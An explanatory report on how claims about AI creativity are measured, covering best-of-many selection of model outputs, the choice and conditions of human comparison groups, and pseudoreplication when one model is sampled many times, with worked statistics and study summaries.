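People also chose the problems. *Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) proposes judging human mathematicians by the part of their work that standard AI tools could not reproduce. Guo lists choosing the problem among the contributions that would deserve credit, along with creating concepts and finding a decisive new way to state a question. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (2026), the mathematician Häggström reports a blunter argument from a fellow researcher, who said that AI lacks genuine creativity because no AI has ever come up with a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström regards this as moving the goalposts.

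Häggström is right about the standard, because hardly any mathematician has posed a question of that rank, and nobody concludes that the rest lack creativity. But everyone already knew what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have to show. Claude did not need to decide what was worth asking, so the two theorems are no evidence that it could.

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had argued in August that current models cannot make the leap to a new idea, as Imperatrice (2026) reports in *« Les IA ne savent pas sauter »*. The Riemann proof might contain such a leap or be a very long chain of routine steps. Mathematicians will be able to tell which once they understand the proof.

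The evidence that the skill carries over to open-ended work is poor so far. In the same autumn that models proved the two theorems, they fell far short of a human training method in Epoch's test, and none of the nine agents satisfied the national laboratories' experts. Zitnik's point about checking probably explains much of this. In biomedicine each test is slow and expensive and gives only a partial answer, so a system cannot try a million hypotheses and keep the one that works. But the difficulty of checking cannot be the only reason, because the models in Epoch's test could measure their own progress by running experiments. Those experiments cost money, and a better score gives a model no guidance on what to try next, whereas a proof checker can reject a faulty step at once.

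### Google's argument about image generators

Google has also made a mathematical argument that its AI is creative, but the argument concerns image generators and does not apply directly to language models. Creative Bloq's *Google thinks maths proves its AI is genuinely creative… but is it?* explains the underlying paper, which Google researcher Zhengdao Chen presented at a major AI conference in 2026.

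This kind of image generator starts from random noise and turns it into a picture in many small steps. At each step, a function called the score gives the direction to move. If the model learned this function perfectly from its training pictures, it would always produce an exact copy of one of them. In practice, a neural network learns a slightly blurred version of the function, so the result can fall between several training pictures.

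In a simple example, the training set is two numbers, −1 and 1, instead of pictures, and the noisy starting point is 0.3. When little noise remains, the exact function's guess at the original is almost exactly 1, because 0.3 is closer to 1 than to −1, so the point moves to 1. A blurred function instead averages these guesses over all positions within a distance of 1 from the point, from −0.7 to 1.3. About 65% of those positions are nearer to 1 and 35% are nearer to −1, so the average guess is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3. The point therefore stays at 0.3, which was not in the training set.

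In the Creative Bloq article, Tom May accepts the mathematics but objects to the word "creative". He argues that finding a midpoint between two pictures is geometry, whereas Van Gogh's skies came from Japanese prints, mental illness and years of experiment with colour, and each painting had a reason behind it. Like the philosophers, May holds that creativity requires an agent, and a theorem about outputs cannot show that a model is one.

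A simpler objection does not depend on agency. The argument shows only that the pictures are new, but the standard definition of creativity also requires value, and a blurred function could just as well settle on an ugly or meaningless picture. The newness is also modest. In Gupta and Pruthi's study, a research proposal that mixed the methods of two or three earlier papers without credit scored 4 out of 5 for copying.

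## Hand-picked examples and best-of-many selection

When someone shows a story as an example of a model's writing, readers take it as typical of the model. They are mistaken if that person picked it from a hundred stories. A mathematical proof doesn't have this problem, because it is correct however many failed attempts came before it. Picking the best outputs is common in company announcements and prize-winning books, and it can change a result by more than the differences researchers are trying to measure.

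### How much picking the best adds

Suppose readers' scores for a model's stories follow a bell curve with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. Each story then has a 0.84 chance of scoring below 6. The best of ten stories scores below 6 only if all ten do, and the chance of that is 0.84 raised to the tenth power, or about 18%. Repeating this calculation for every possible score gives the average score of the best story.

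| Stories written | Best story's average lead over the model's mean, in standard deviations | Average score of the best story |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 8.2 |

Suppose people's stories score one standard deviation higher on average than a model's, with the same spread, so that a typical human story beats 84% of the model's. A reader who compares the model's best of ten with a typical human story will still probably think the model writes better. Even picking the better of two raises the average score by 0.56 standard deviations, more than the 0.45 by which Claude's research ideas beat people's for novelty in the study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto.

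Whether or not quality follows a bell curve, the chance that 100 independent attempts include at least one from the model's own top 1% is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With ten attempts it is about 10%, and with 300 about 95%.

The gains in the table apply only if the person choosing has the same taste as the readers. If the chooser's ratings correlate with the readers' at 0.5, the gain halves, so the pick from ten is on average only 0.77 standard deviations above the mean, and if the chooser guesses, there is no gain. Si's team had Claude generate 4,000 short ideas per topic and rank them, but Claude was a poor judge of research ideas, so the ranking may have added little.

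The gain from selection also depends on how much a model's outputs vary. At a low temperature, a model's stories might score 5 on average with a standard deviation of 0.5, and at a high temperature 4.5 with a standard deviation of 1.2. The higher temperature makes the typical story worse but raises the average score of the best of ten from about 5.8 to 6.3. Someone who looks only at the best outputs could conclude that a higher temperature improves a model's writing, even though most users would get worse stories.

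### Published examples

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced an early model called GPT-2, included some impressive samples and admitted in a footnote that they were "hand-chosen". OpenAI said that a good sample took a few tries. GPT-2 wrote something reasonable about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, but could do poorly on technical ones. At a 50% success rate, four tries give a 94% chance of at least one reasonable text. Three months later, OpenAI released about 250,000 outputs for each version and setting of the model, so anyone could compare the chosen samples with ordinary ones.

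Sam Altman disclosed much less in March 2025, when he posted a short story by an unnamed, unreleased model on X, according to The Week's *OpenAI's new model is 'really good' at creative writing*. In the post, reprinted in *They Took MY Job?*, he included the prompt, which asked for a metafictional story (one that draws attention to being fiction) about AI and grief, but did not say how many stories the model had written or whether he had tried other prompts.

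Altman wrote that this was the first time he had been "really struck" by something written by AI, so the story was exceptional among the AI writing he had read. If it was the new model's first answer, it would be fair evidence of progress, but outsiders could not check this by running the prompt again. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just wrote the most beautiful short story* still drew a broad lesson about AI and writers from this one example.

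*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 paper on GPT-4 by Microsoft researchers, also relied on individual examples. In Communications of the ACM, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that nobody had revealed anything about GPT-4's architecture or training text. Without knowing the training text, readers cannot tell whether a striking example closely resembles something in it.

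The fall 2026 issue of *Dædalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, included "The Last Hours", a story about Alan Turing's death that AI systems wrote with a great deal of human help. Felapton (2026), in *GenAI is like a magnet for poor decision-making*, quotes the editors' record of the process. The editors got a first draft from a platform at MIT and had a second system add material from an essay by David Leavitt. Then they had Claude revise it several times, telling it to remove clichés, restore passages it had dropped and add a scene based on an E. M. Forster story. According to D'Ammassa (2026), in *Galaxy-brain ass-backward literary quackery*, the journal's staff found a draft subpar, and more feedback and prompts followed.

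The editors disclosed far more than Altman did, but in a separate piece. The story appeared under the name of an invented author, Bridget Voss, whose biography falsely claimed publications in three real magazines. As Felapton points out, people can share the story without the disclosure.

Repeated revision is a form of selection. If an editor keeps the better of the old draft and a new one for ten rounds, and the model writes each draft from scratch, the result is the best of 11 drafts. Revising can do better than that, because each new draft starts from the best one so far and includes the editor's ideas. *Background* (2026) introduces a science-fiction story written mostly by Claude Fable 5 over 10 or 12 rounds of criticism from a human, who also wrote some of the prose. Stories written this way are evidence of what a model and an attentive editor can do together, but only weak evidence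 of what the model would write alone.

Jhave (2026), in *The Long Afternoon*, published a story by Claude Opus 4.7 with the date, the prompt and the description "one-shot". That term normally means the model received a single prompt and made no revisions, but Jhave could still have run the prompt several times and kept the best result.

Literary prizes add a second round of selection, since a jury chooses among texts that their authors have already chosen. *Award-Winning AI Literature* lists several examples. Zuzana Husárová and Ľubomír Panák trained GPT-2 on 2,108 Slovak works, then selected and lightly edited its poems, and the resulting book won a national poetry prize in 2021. Japan's Hoshi Shinichi award, which allows AI, received 2,107 entries for its 2026 round, and the organisers counted 491 of them as partly AI-made. Three of the four winners in the general division had used AI,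 though one apparently used it only to name a fictional disease. Another winner, En Shijima, said that working with AI felt more like "choosing" than "writing".

Selection does not always favour text written by AI. In 2022 Kamome Ashizawa made 101 stories with AI in three weeks, and the one that Ashizawa had mostly written personally won a prize in the same competition.

### Poems picked by people and poems drawn at random

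Köbis and Mossink (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, measured the effect of selection directly. They gave GPT-2 the first two lines of poems by professionals such as Maya Angelou and Hermann Hesse and had it write several continuations of each. One group of readers got the continuation that both researchers thought best, and another group got one drawn at random from the same outputs.

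In one part of the experiment, 185 people read ten pairs of poems, each with one by a human and one by GPT-2, and tried to tell which was which. They could earn €0.50 for a correct answer. In another part, 384 people said which poem in each pair they liked more.

| Result out of ten pairs | GPT-2 poems drawn at random | GPT-2 poems picked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly identified the human poem | 6.55 | 5.37 |
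| Preferred the human poem | 6.69 | 6.23 |

Guessing would give 5 correct answers. Readers did clearly better than that with the random poems, but their result with the hand-picked poems was not significantly different from guessing (p = 0.07). Hand-picking the poems removed about three-quarters of the readers' advantage over guessing.

The effect on preference was smaller, and readers still liked the human poems more. This may be because the researchers could throw out poems with obvious faults. In its GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI listed repetition, sudden changes of topic and fires burning under water among the model's typical failures. A poem without such faults is harder to recognise as machine-written, but it is not necessarily good.

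The paper's full title says that people "cannot differentiate" AI-generated from human-written poetry, but this was true only of the hand-picked poems. Across both groups, readers were right in an average of 5.94 pairs out of ten, significantly better than chance. One sentence in the results swaps the labels for the two conditions, but the figures and the rest of the paper agree with each other.

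An earlier experiment in the same paper had a subtler imbalance. Thirty people without poetry training wrote poems from two given opening lines, and the researchers removed entries that broke basic rules, such as those against gibberish and plagiarism. GPT-2's poems also had to show some poetic feature, such as rhyme or alliteration, and the researchers chose ten that qualified. Readers identified the human poem 50.2% of the time. Köbis and Mossink acknowledge that the stricter rule may have helped GPT-2, which was one of their reasons for running the second experiment.

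Newer models seem to need less help from human selection. Porter and Machery's readers did no better than chance at telling ChatGPT-3.5's poems from human ones, although nobody had picked out the best poems. *Creating a digital poet* generated 30 poems with one basic prompt and no further instructions about style, then showed them to readers at random. Those readers could not tell them from human poems either, but people had shaped the model through a long poetry workshop before the test.

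### Less visible kinds of selection

Researchers can also select results without hand-picking individual outputs, for example by trying several prompts or temperatures and reporting the best. Suppose a team tests ten equally good prompts, with eight outputs each. Chance alone will put the highest-scoring prompt's average about 0.54 standard deviations above its true value. With 500 outputs per prompt, the error falls to about 0.07. The usual remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of outputs and report results from a fresh set, preferably on new tasks.

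Large samples remove the statistical error, but the comparison may still be unfair. GPT-4's score of 85.6 on the ten-word test was its highest across three temperature settings. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues reported all three scores, but a journalist who quoted only 85.6 would be comparing a tuned model with people who had taken the test once under standard instructions. Stevenson's team in Amsterdam also tuned GPT-3 beforehand, but the model still scored lower than the students on originality, which makes that result stronger.

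Discarding failures also inflates a model's scores. If researchers drop the worst fifth of its outputs as unusable, its average rises by about 0.35 standard deviations. Some exclusions are reasonable, such as dropping an answer that a broken connection cut off. But a refusal or a page of nonsense is part of what a user would get, so dropping it makes the model look more reliable than it is.

A headline can also rest on the best of several measures. If a study compares a model with people on ten unrelated measures and there is no real difference on any, the chance that at least one significantly favours the model is about 22%. Measures of the same texts are usually correlated, so the true chance is often lower. *An A.I. model faced off against 24 graduate students* (Guzik, 2023), published in Fortune, reports only that GPT-4 placed in the top 1% for originality. It omits the less consistent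 result for flexibility, though this is a fairly mild omission because GPT-4 scored very high on that too. The headline says "graduate students", but the article's text says they were undergraduates.

The same arithmetic applies to whole studies if journals publish only the striking ones.

### Studies that did not select

Many of the formal studies did not pick the best outputs, so cherry-picking does not explain GPT-4's high scores in them. Guzik's team had all eight of GPT-4's submissions scored. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues compared averages over all of a model's answers, and Hubert's team ran only one GPT-4 session per participant.

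The Czech poetry study *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* aimed for ordinary output. The researchers used a plain instruction ("You are a proficient Czech poet.") because they wanted the sort of text that people will post online in large quantities with little effort. They rightly caution that their material does not represent AI's full creative potential. Showcases, in turn, do not represent ordinary use.

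### When picking the best is fair

Angelou and Hesse presumably also threw away many lines, and publishers and editors then chose among their poems, so comparing one of these poems with a random GPT-2 output gives the human side a large advantage in selection. Köbis and Mossink treat both of their selection methods as realistic. Picking the best output resembles using a model as a writing aid, and picking one at random resembles a chatbot whose answers nobody checks before they appear.

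Judging a system by the best of its many outputs is fair if the system itself picks that output, as in Si's study, where a program generated ideas, ranked them and submitted the top one. If a person picks it, the result shows what the person and the model can do together.

Human stories should also go through the same selection as the model's. In the example above, where people's stories average 6 and the model's average 5, taking the best of ten from each gives about 7.5 for people and 6.5 for the model. This restores the one-point human lead that selecting only the model's best stories had reversed.

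Giving a model more attempts than a person is reasonable when comparing writing time, since a model can write 100 stories in the time a person takes to write one. But someone has to read the stories to choose the best, and reading 100 stories of 1,400 words each takes more than nine hours at 250 words a minute. A model could do the reading if it were a good judge, but the one that Tutone and colleagues tested gave every AI-written story full marks, so its scores could not have identified the best.

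### What a report should disclose

Köbis and Mossink call for standard selection protocols and suggest letting other participants, rather than the researchers, choose the texts. Whoever does the choosing, a reader needs to know:

- the model, its version, the date and the settings, with the full prompt and any other prompts tried first;
- how many outputs the model produced, and how many the researchers excluded and why;
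- who or what made the choice, by what standard, and whether the chooser had seen the human texts;
- any editing, further prompts or human-written passages;
- what selection the human texts went through.

For a single showcase story, most of this fits in two sentences. The author could also post ten outputs drawn at random from the same prompt, so readers can see how much the chosen story differs from the usual result.

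## Who the human comparison group is and how it was tested

Even when its outputs are sampled fairly, a model can easily beat people who had little time, little reason to try or no training in the task. Whether a model is "better than humans" therefore depends on who took the test and under what conditions. The clearest example is a 2023 result that another team repeated, first under the original conditions and then under conditions more favorable to the human participants.

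### Thirty seconds per object

*Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task* (Koivisto and Grassini, 2023) compared 256 people with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Copy.ai, a commercial writing tool built on GPT-3. The participants were recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research volunteers, and were paid £2 for about 13 minutes. They had 30 seconds per object to think of creative uses for a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. They were told that quality mattered more than quantity.

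Each of the three chatbots responded to the four objects in 11 sessions. In a pilot, GPT-3.5 always gave ten ideas, while people typically gave three. The researchers therefore told the chatbots how many ideas to give, based on the distribution of how many people gave, and limited each idea to three words. Six raters, who did not know that some answers came from AI, scored every idea from 1 to 5.

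Chatbots' ideas had an average rating of 2.91, compared with 2.47 for people's. If people's scores followed a bell curve, the average chatbot session beat about four-fifths of them. Each side's best idea per object averaged 3.61 for chatbots and 3.18 for people. After an adjustment for the number of ideas, chatbots led by 0.45 points on all ideas and 0.40 on the best ones. Chatbots also had a higher average semantic distance, 0.95 compared with 0.91. Of the individual chatbots, only GPT-4 had significantly higher ratings than people. Raters liked its idea of turning a box into a "cat amusement park" better than "cat playhouse", which GPT-3.5 and one person had suggested.

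People also gave more bad answers. In 7% of trials, a person's best idea scored below 2, while no chatbot's best idea scored that low. The raters had to give a 1 to missing or confusing answers, and a few people may have run out of time. But the chatbots still led when the researchers left out the weakest participants.

The title's claim about the best humans is weaker than it looks. Koivisto and Grassini compared the highest human score with the highest chatbot score for each object, on both ratings and semantic distance, and the best human scored higher in six of the eight comparisons. But there were 256 people and only 33 chatbot sessions. If both groups were equally good, the top score would come from a person 89% of the time, or in about seven of eight comparisons, so six is no evidence that the best people are better than a chatbot's best sessions.

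### Two minutes per object

Carolus, Koch and Feng (2025), in *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*, suspected that the original test's limit of 30 seconds per object had put people at a disadvantage, because people think and type slowly and researchers usually allow two or three minutes. In January 2024 they recruited 100 people through Prolific, and 50 of them repeated the original test. The other 50 had two minutes per object and were told to give as many ideas as possible and that quality and quantity both mattered. The chatbots did both versions, with 33 sessions of the first and 60 of the second.

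The chatbots kept their lead on average scores in both versions, but they led on best ideas only in the original one. The formula that the team fitted to the ratings of each participant's best ideas is

rating = 2.68 + 0.02 F + 0.08 A + 0.16 G − 0.16 A G

where F is the number of ideas the participant gave, A is −1 for the original version and 1 for the longer one, and G is −1 for a person and 1 for a chatbot. (The paper describes A and G as coded 0 and 1, but that would make people's gain from the longer version too small to be significant, and the paper reports a significant gain.)

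If a person and a chatbot have the same number of ideas, the first two terms are the same for both. The other terms add up to −0.40 for the person and 0.24 for the chatbot in the original version, and to 0.08 for both in the longer version. The same calculation for average ratings gives the first row of this table.

| Chatbots' lead over people, in points on the five-point scale | 30 seconds | Two minutes |
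|---|---|---|
| Average of all ideas | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Best idea per object | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The change in the first row was not significant (p = 0.24), but the change in the second was (p < 0.001). Three-quarters of the second change came from people, whose best ideas improved by 0.48 points. The chatbots' best ideas got slightly worse, but chance could explain the decline.

Extra time probably helps a person's best idea more than the average because the first ideas tend to be obvious. In a larger study, described below, both people and models had more novel but less useful ideas in the second half of their lists. A 30-second limit may stop people before they reach their more novel ideas.

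The replication changed the time limit and the instructions together, so it is unclear which of them helped. Google's Bard gave no usable answers to the original prompt and was included only in the longer version, where it may have lowered the chatbots' scores. The raters agreed poorly with one another, and with 50 people and 60 sessions, a modest difference could easily go undetected.

This time the groups were almost equal in size, with 100 people and 93 chatbot sessions, and people no longer had the top scores. The highest rating was 5 in both groups, and the highest semantic distance was 1.11 for people and 1.20 for chatbots. This fits the suspicion that people had the top scores in the 2023 study largely because there were more of them.

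In a second experiment, Carolus and colleagues gave 50 other people 30 puzzles from the Remote Associates Test, with 15 seconds to find each linking word. People solved 13.2 on average, and GPT-4 solved 24.2. On the ten easiest puzzles, people and the chatbots as a group did not differ significantly, so the short time limit may have hurt people mainly on the harder ones.

### Averages borrowed from other studies

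Both of these teams gave people and chatbots the same task and used the same raters. Latif, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative evaluation of OpenAI O1 and human performance in higher order cognition*, tested no people. They asked o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model, for unusual uses of a paper clip, a brick and a can, and an automatic scorer gave its ideas an average of 2.98 for originality. They compared this with a human average of 1.74 from an earlier study, in which trained experts had rated the ideas of 68 university students. The model's ideas may have been more original, or the scorer may give higher marks than the experts did. Nobody can tell without scoring both sets of ideas the same way.

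The paper also contains errors that affect how strong the result looks. It reports a z-score of 0.71, but that is the students' standard deviation. The z-score should be the gap divided by that figure, 1.24 / 0.71, or about 1.75. The introduction lists creative thinking among the areas in which the model outperformed "human experts", although the comparison group was students.

When researchers have the answers of participants from an earlier study, the same judges can rate them alongside the model's, which avoids differences in scoring. Published norms, such as those for the Torrance tests, are better than an average taken from an earlier study because the same scoring rules apply to everyone. But the people whose scores make up the norms took the test under a time limit, which GPT-4 did not have.

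### Volunteers with little at stake

People paid a flat fee for finishing a test earn the same amount however ordinary their ideas are. Domanti and colleagues reviewed eight earlier comparisons of people and models and listed paid Prolific participants as a main limitation of four. Carolus and colleagues suspect that some of their participants did the minimum needed to get paid. Koivisto and Grassini excluded 23 people who failed attention checks, but the checks were easy visual tasks. A participant could pass them and still type the first uses for an object that came to mind.

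Paid participants may also ask a chatbot for their answers. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite an estimate that 33–46% of crowd workers do this. Copying from a chatbot makes the human answers more like the model's, so it makes the model look worse than it is, whereas low effort by participants makes it look better.

If a third of the human answers in Koivisto and Grassini's study had come from chatbots and averaged 2.91, as the chatbots' own answers did, the genuine human answers would have averaged 2.25 instead of the 2.47 measured for the whole human group. The chatbots' true lead would then have been 0.66 points instead of 0.44.

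Participants given two minutes had enough time to consult a chatbot, while those given 30 seconds had little chance to. Chatbot use could in principle explain why people did better with more time, and Carolus and colleagues do not list it among their study's limitations. But copying from a chatbot should have raised people's average scores as well as their best ones, and the chatbots' lead on average scores did not shrink significantly.

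### Applicants in an entrance exam

An exam at a test centre largely avoids both problems. *Large Language Models show both individual and collective creativity comparable to humans* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used the answers of 467 applicants to a master's programme in China, who did the tasks on computers as part of the admission assessment. All had a bachelor's degree, and their average age was 27.6. The programme was in a social science and included no formal training in creativity.

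The team wrote 13 new tasks in Chinese, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Two asked for ideas for surviving on a desert island, six posed practical problems such as saving water or improving a bicycle, and five asked for an advert or short stories. The applicants knew that the test measured creativity, so the team also told the models to be original. In spring 2023, the team tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude and two Chinese models, Qwen and SparkDesk. Psychology students rated the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

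For each task, the team worked out where each model's average score would rank among the applicants' scores. Claude and GPT-4 ranked at the 52nd percentile on average and GPT-3.5 at the 37th. Across all five models, the average was the 59th percentile for practical problems, the 55th for the desert-island tasks and the 25th for writing.

Even the result for writing may overstate how well some models did, because the raters scored only the answers that followed the task's rules, while a user would have received the others too. One task asked for a story of at most 120 characters that connected six emojis in order. Of the applicants' stories, 76% were valid, compared with all of Claude's, 49% of GPT-4's and 15% of GPT-3.5's.

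The best models beat about half of the applicants, while the average chatbot session in Koivisto and Grassini's study beat about four-fifths of the volunteers. The applicants had more reason to try, but they also did different tasks and had five to ten minutes for most of those tasks. To isolate the effect of motivation, researchers would have to give the same tasks to applicants and paid volunteers.

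Changing the task can also reverse the result within a single study. In *Creativity and AI* (Charness and Grieco, 2026), 738 people rated answers without knowing their source. Human answers scored higher than those of three versions of ChatGPT on open tasks and lower on closed ones.

### Ten answers against ten people

Cambridge Judge Business School's announcement of the 13-task study, *New study challenges belief that AI can’t handle creative tasks* (2024), led with a different finding, that a model answering ten times has the collective creativity of 8 to 10 people.

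To get this figure, Sun and colleagues mixed ten answers from one model with the answers of randomly chosen applicants and looked at the ten highest-rated. They varied the number of applicants until half of the top ten came from people. This took ten applicants for GPT-4 and Claude, nine for the Chinese models and eight for GPT-3.5.

The finding is less impressive than it sounds, because ten model answers would match ten people's if the two were equally good. The result means that one GPT-4 answer is about as good as one applicant's, which is much the same as ranking at the 52nd percentile. It is also weak evidence about outstanding ideas, because the top ten of 20 mixed answers are just the better half.

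People wrote more of the best answers. When the team combined all the answers to each task, the models wrote only about a third of the top ten. Most tasks had roughly as many answers from models as from people, so the models would have written about half of the top ten if their answers had been as good. The models wrote up to 64% of the top answers to the practical problems and, mainly because of GPT-4, 79% of the top stories built around three keywords, but people wrote most of the top answers to the desert-island tasks and the other writing tasks.

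When the team used more than ten answers from the models, they needed about two extra answers to balance each extra person, probably because the top ten is a smaller and more selective share of a larger mixture. In writing, even seven extra answers did not balance one more person.

### Pairs and teams

Sun and colleagues combined the work of people who had answered alone, but people also think up ideas together. In McAuliffe (2026), *Q&A*, the psychologist Clin Lai argues that a chatbot that replies is more like a human partner than a tool, so the fairer comparison may be with two people working together.

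Lai and colleagues at Penn State compared 68 pairs of people with 72 pairs made up of one person and GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The partners took turns listing unusual uses for objects and writing short stories. The human pairs produced about 10 uses per object and the mixed pairs about 12. GPT-4o's ideas were roughly 13 words long, while people's were about three.

The mixed pairs seemed more original until the researchers accounted for length. The human pairs' ideas were more varied, and this advantage grew as they went on. People who worked with GPT-4o also had less varied ideas of their own than people with a human partner. Lai suggests they may have been less engaged. *Creative or Uncreative Partner*, a preprint of the work, calls the AI advantage "illusory", which is fair for this model and these tasks.

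An earlier experiment had a similar result. According to BGR's *Two Humans Are More Creative Than One Human With ChatGPT, Study Shows*, 202 university students in Germany each worked with another student, ChatGPT or Google. Dolan (2025) reports in *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds* that the human pairs had more original ideas than the people who used AI or internet search.

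Models working without a human partner did far better in Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*. The researchers compared 341 ideas from 114 teams of three or six people with 4,541 ideas from teams of models, including GPT-4.1 and o3. The tasks included reducing plastic waste and deliberately odd problems such as a "sorry pandemic". Five people rated every idea for novelty and usefulness without knowing its source, and the researchers multiplied the two ratings to get a creativity score.

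The model teams scored 0.297 on average and the human teams 0.151, a gap of 1.5 standard deviations. The models' ideas were much more novel and about equally useful. Single models also beat the human teams, with averages between 0.253 and 0.306. The models' best idea scored 0.77 and the people's best 0.48, but the models had 13 times as many ideas. Comparing the best 5% of each side's ideas is fairer, and the models still scored higher, at 0.53 to 0.37.

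The results of Hu and colleagues and the Penn State team are compatible. The Penn State team studied how working with a model affects people, and its main finding was about how much the ideas differed from one another. Hu and colleagues had models work alone and rated each idea separately.

Teams may also be an easy group to beat. Sun and colleagues point to abundant evidence that people who brainstorm separately and then combine their ideas do better than people who brainstorm together. In Hu and colleagues' study, human teams of six scored no better than teams of three. A stricter test would compare the models with the combined ideas of six people who worked alone.

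### Professionals and average people

Few studies include people who do creative work for a living. Sun and colleagues summarise 21 earlier comparisons, and only three of the summaries mention professionals or experts. Carolus and colleagues acknowledge that designers, writers or musicians might have matched or beaten the chatbots in their tests.

Professionals outperform models in some comparisons but not all. They wrote better stories than the models of 2023, and actors scored higher on word chains than models or ordinary adults did. But a 2024 study that Sun and colleagues summarise found that GPT-4's product ideas were more creative than those of both laypeople and creative professionals.

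Average people are still the right comparison for some purposes. Someone who asks a chatbot for a birthday poem would otherwise write one in a few spare minutes, without training, so it hardly matters to them whether a poet could do better. A claim about what "most people" can do also has to be tested on ordinary people. The exact mix may matter little, at least among graduates, since Sun and colleagues found few differences by age, sex or work experience, and none by field of study.

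Each comparison group answers a different question:

| Comparison group | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Paid volunteers | Does a chatbot have better ideas than an ordinary person who makes a modest effort? |
| Exam candidates | Does it do as well as educated people who are trying hard? |
| Published norms | Where would its score rank among earlier test-takers? |
| Professionals | Could it do a specialist's work? |
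| Pairs of people | Is a chatbot as good a partner as a colleague? |
| Teams of people | Could models replace a brainstorming meeting? |

Which row is relevant depends on what the reader wants to use the model for. A publisher thinking of replacing its copywriters learns little from the first row, and a student who wants help with a party invitation learns little from the fourth.

The time limit must also suit the question. Thirty seconds is reasonable for testing whether a chatbot is quicker than a person, but even two minutes is far less than most creative work takes. The researchers who competed with Claude spent an average of 5.5 hours on each proposal.

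## Small samples and pooled results

The Arkansas study by Hubert's team compared 151 people with 151 GPT-4 sessions, but all the sessions used the same model. Such a study can measure one model precisely and still show little about language models in general. Two research teams have pooled results from many studies to get a broader answer, but their averages also depend on decisions about what to count.

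### One model asked many times

Measuring one person's height 151 times gives a precise figure for that person but almost no information about the average height of people. Pseudoreplication means treating such repeated measurements as separate cases. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%.

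*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) distinguishes observations from cases. Each answer from a language model is an observation, but the number of cases depends on what the researcher wants to draw a conclusion about. If the conclusion is about models, 20 answers from one model make one case, even if each answer comes from a new session. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that fresh sessions may be independent draws from one model's range of possible answers, but they are not independent in the way that different people's answers are.

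Medical researchers have the same problem when they test a treatment on whole clinics, since patients at one clinic tend to resemble each other. They correct for it with the effective sample size:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of patients in a clinic, and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between clinics. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* defines ρ as b / (b + w), where b is the variance between clinics and w is the variance within them. For language models, each model corresponds to a clinic and its sessions correspond to the patients.

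The formula comes from adding two error variances. Suppose a team picks one model at random and averages n sessions. The result will differ from the average for all models partly because models differ, which contributes a variance of b, and partly because sessions vary by chance, which contributes w / n. If the total variance b + w is 1, then b equals ρ and w equals 1 − ρ, so the error variance is ρ + (1 − ρ) / n, or (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n. The average of n independent cases would have an error variance of 1 / n, so the effective sample size is one divided by the error variance, or n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

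With 151 sessions and ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is 151 / (1 + 150 × 0.5), or about 2. For a claim about models in general, the 151 sessions provide about as much information as one answer each from two randomly chosen models. Running more sessions hardly helps, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1 / ρ, which is 2 here.

The 0.5 is only an example, but a recent experiment suggests the true figure can be higher. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. An automatic scorer rated the answers for originality. Differences between models accounted for 41% of the variation in originality and differences between prompts for 36%. Another 12% came from particular models responding unusually well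 or badly to particular prompts, and only 11% from repeated runs of the same model and prompt.

Most studies use a single prompt, so the variation between prompts drops out of the calculation and ρ is (41 + 12) / (41 + 12 + 11), or about 0.83. A hundred sessions then count as about 1.2 independent cases. This figure may be extreme. The researchers tested only one object, and they averaged the roughly 48 ideas in each answer, which smooths out much of the chance variation between runs. Their models also ranged from a fairly small one by Mistral to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and a set of similar models would differ less.

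### When every session counts

None of this matters if the claim is about one model. *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication* makes the same point about measuring one mouse several times, which misleads only if researchers want to learn about other mice too. The 151 sessions are good evidence of how GPT-4 answered the Arkansas prompts at the time, which is what someone deciding whether to use GPT-4 would want to know.

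Repeated runs also show how much a model's answers vary. Haase and colleagues found that a model's average originality settles quickly as runs are added, but they recommend at least 50 runs to estimate how often it produces exceptional answers.

Overgeneralization usually starts in titles and headlines. The Arkansas paper's title refers to "artificial intelligence generative language models", but the team tested only GPT-4.

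### Few models, few objects

A study can support a claim about models in general if it tests many models and counts each one once. Dinu, Florescu and Resceanu (2025), in *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models*, tested 24 people and 24 models on inventing words and using metaphors. An automatic scorer gave the models higher marks for originality, elaboration and flexibility, and the models did better on six of the eight tasks.

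Even a sample of 24 models probably contains fewer than 24 independent cases, because models from one company share training text and methods, and companies often build one model from another. The usual statistical tests are also too lenient when there are few models. According to *GYROval* (2026), tests that should give a false alarm 5% of the time do so 8–12% of the time with 11 to 20 models. Lin advises researchers with fewer than five models to describe the results for those models and not generalise.

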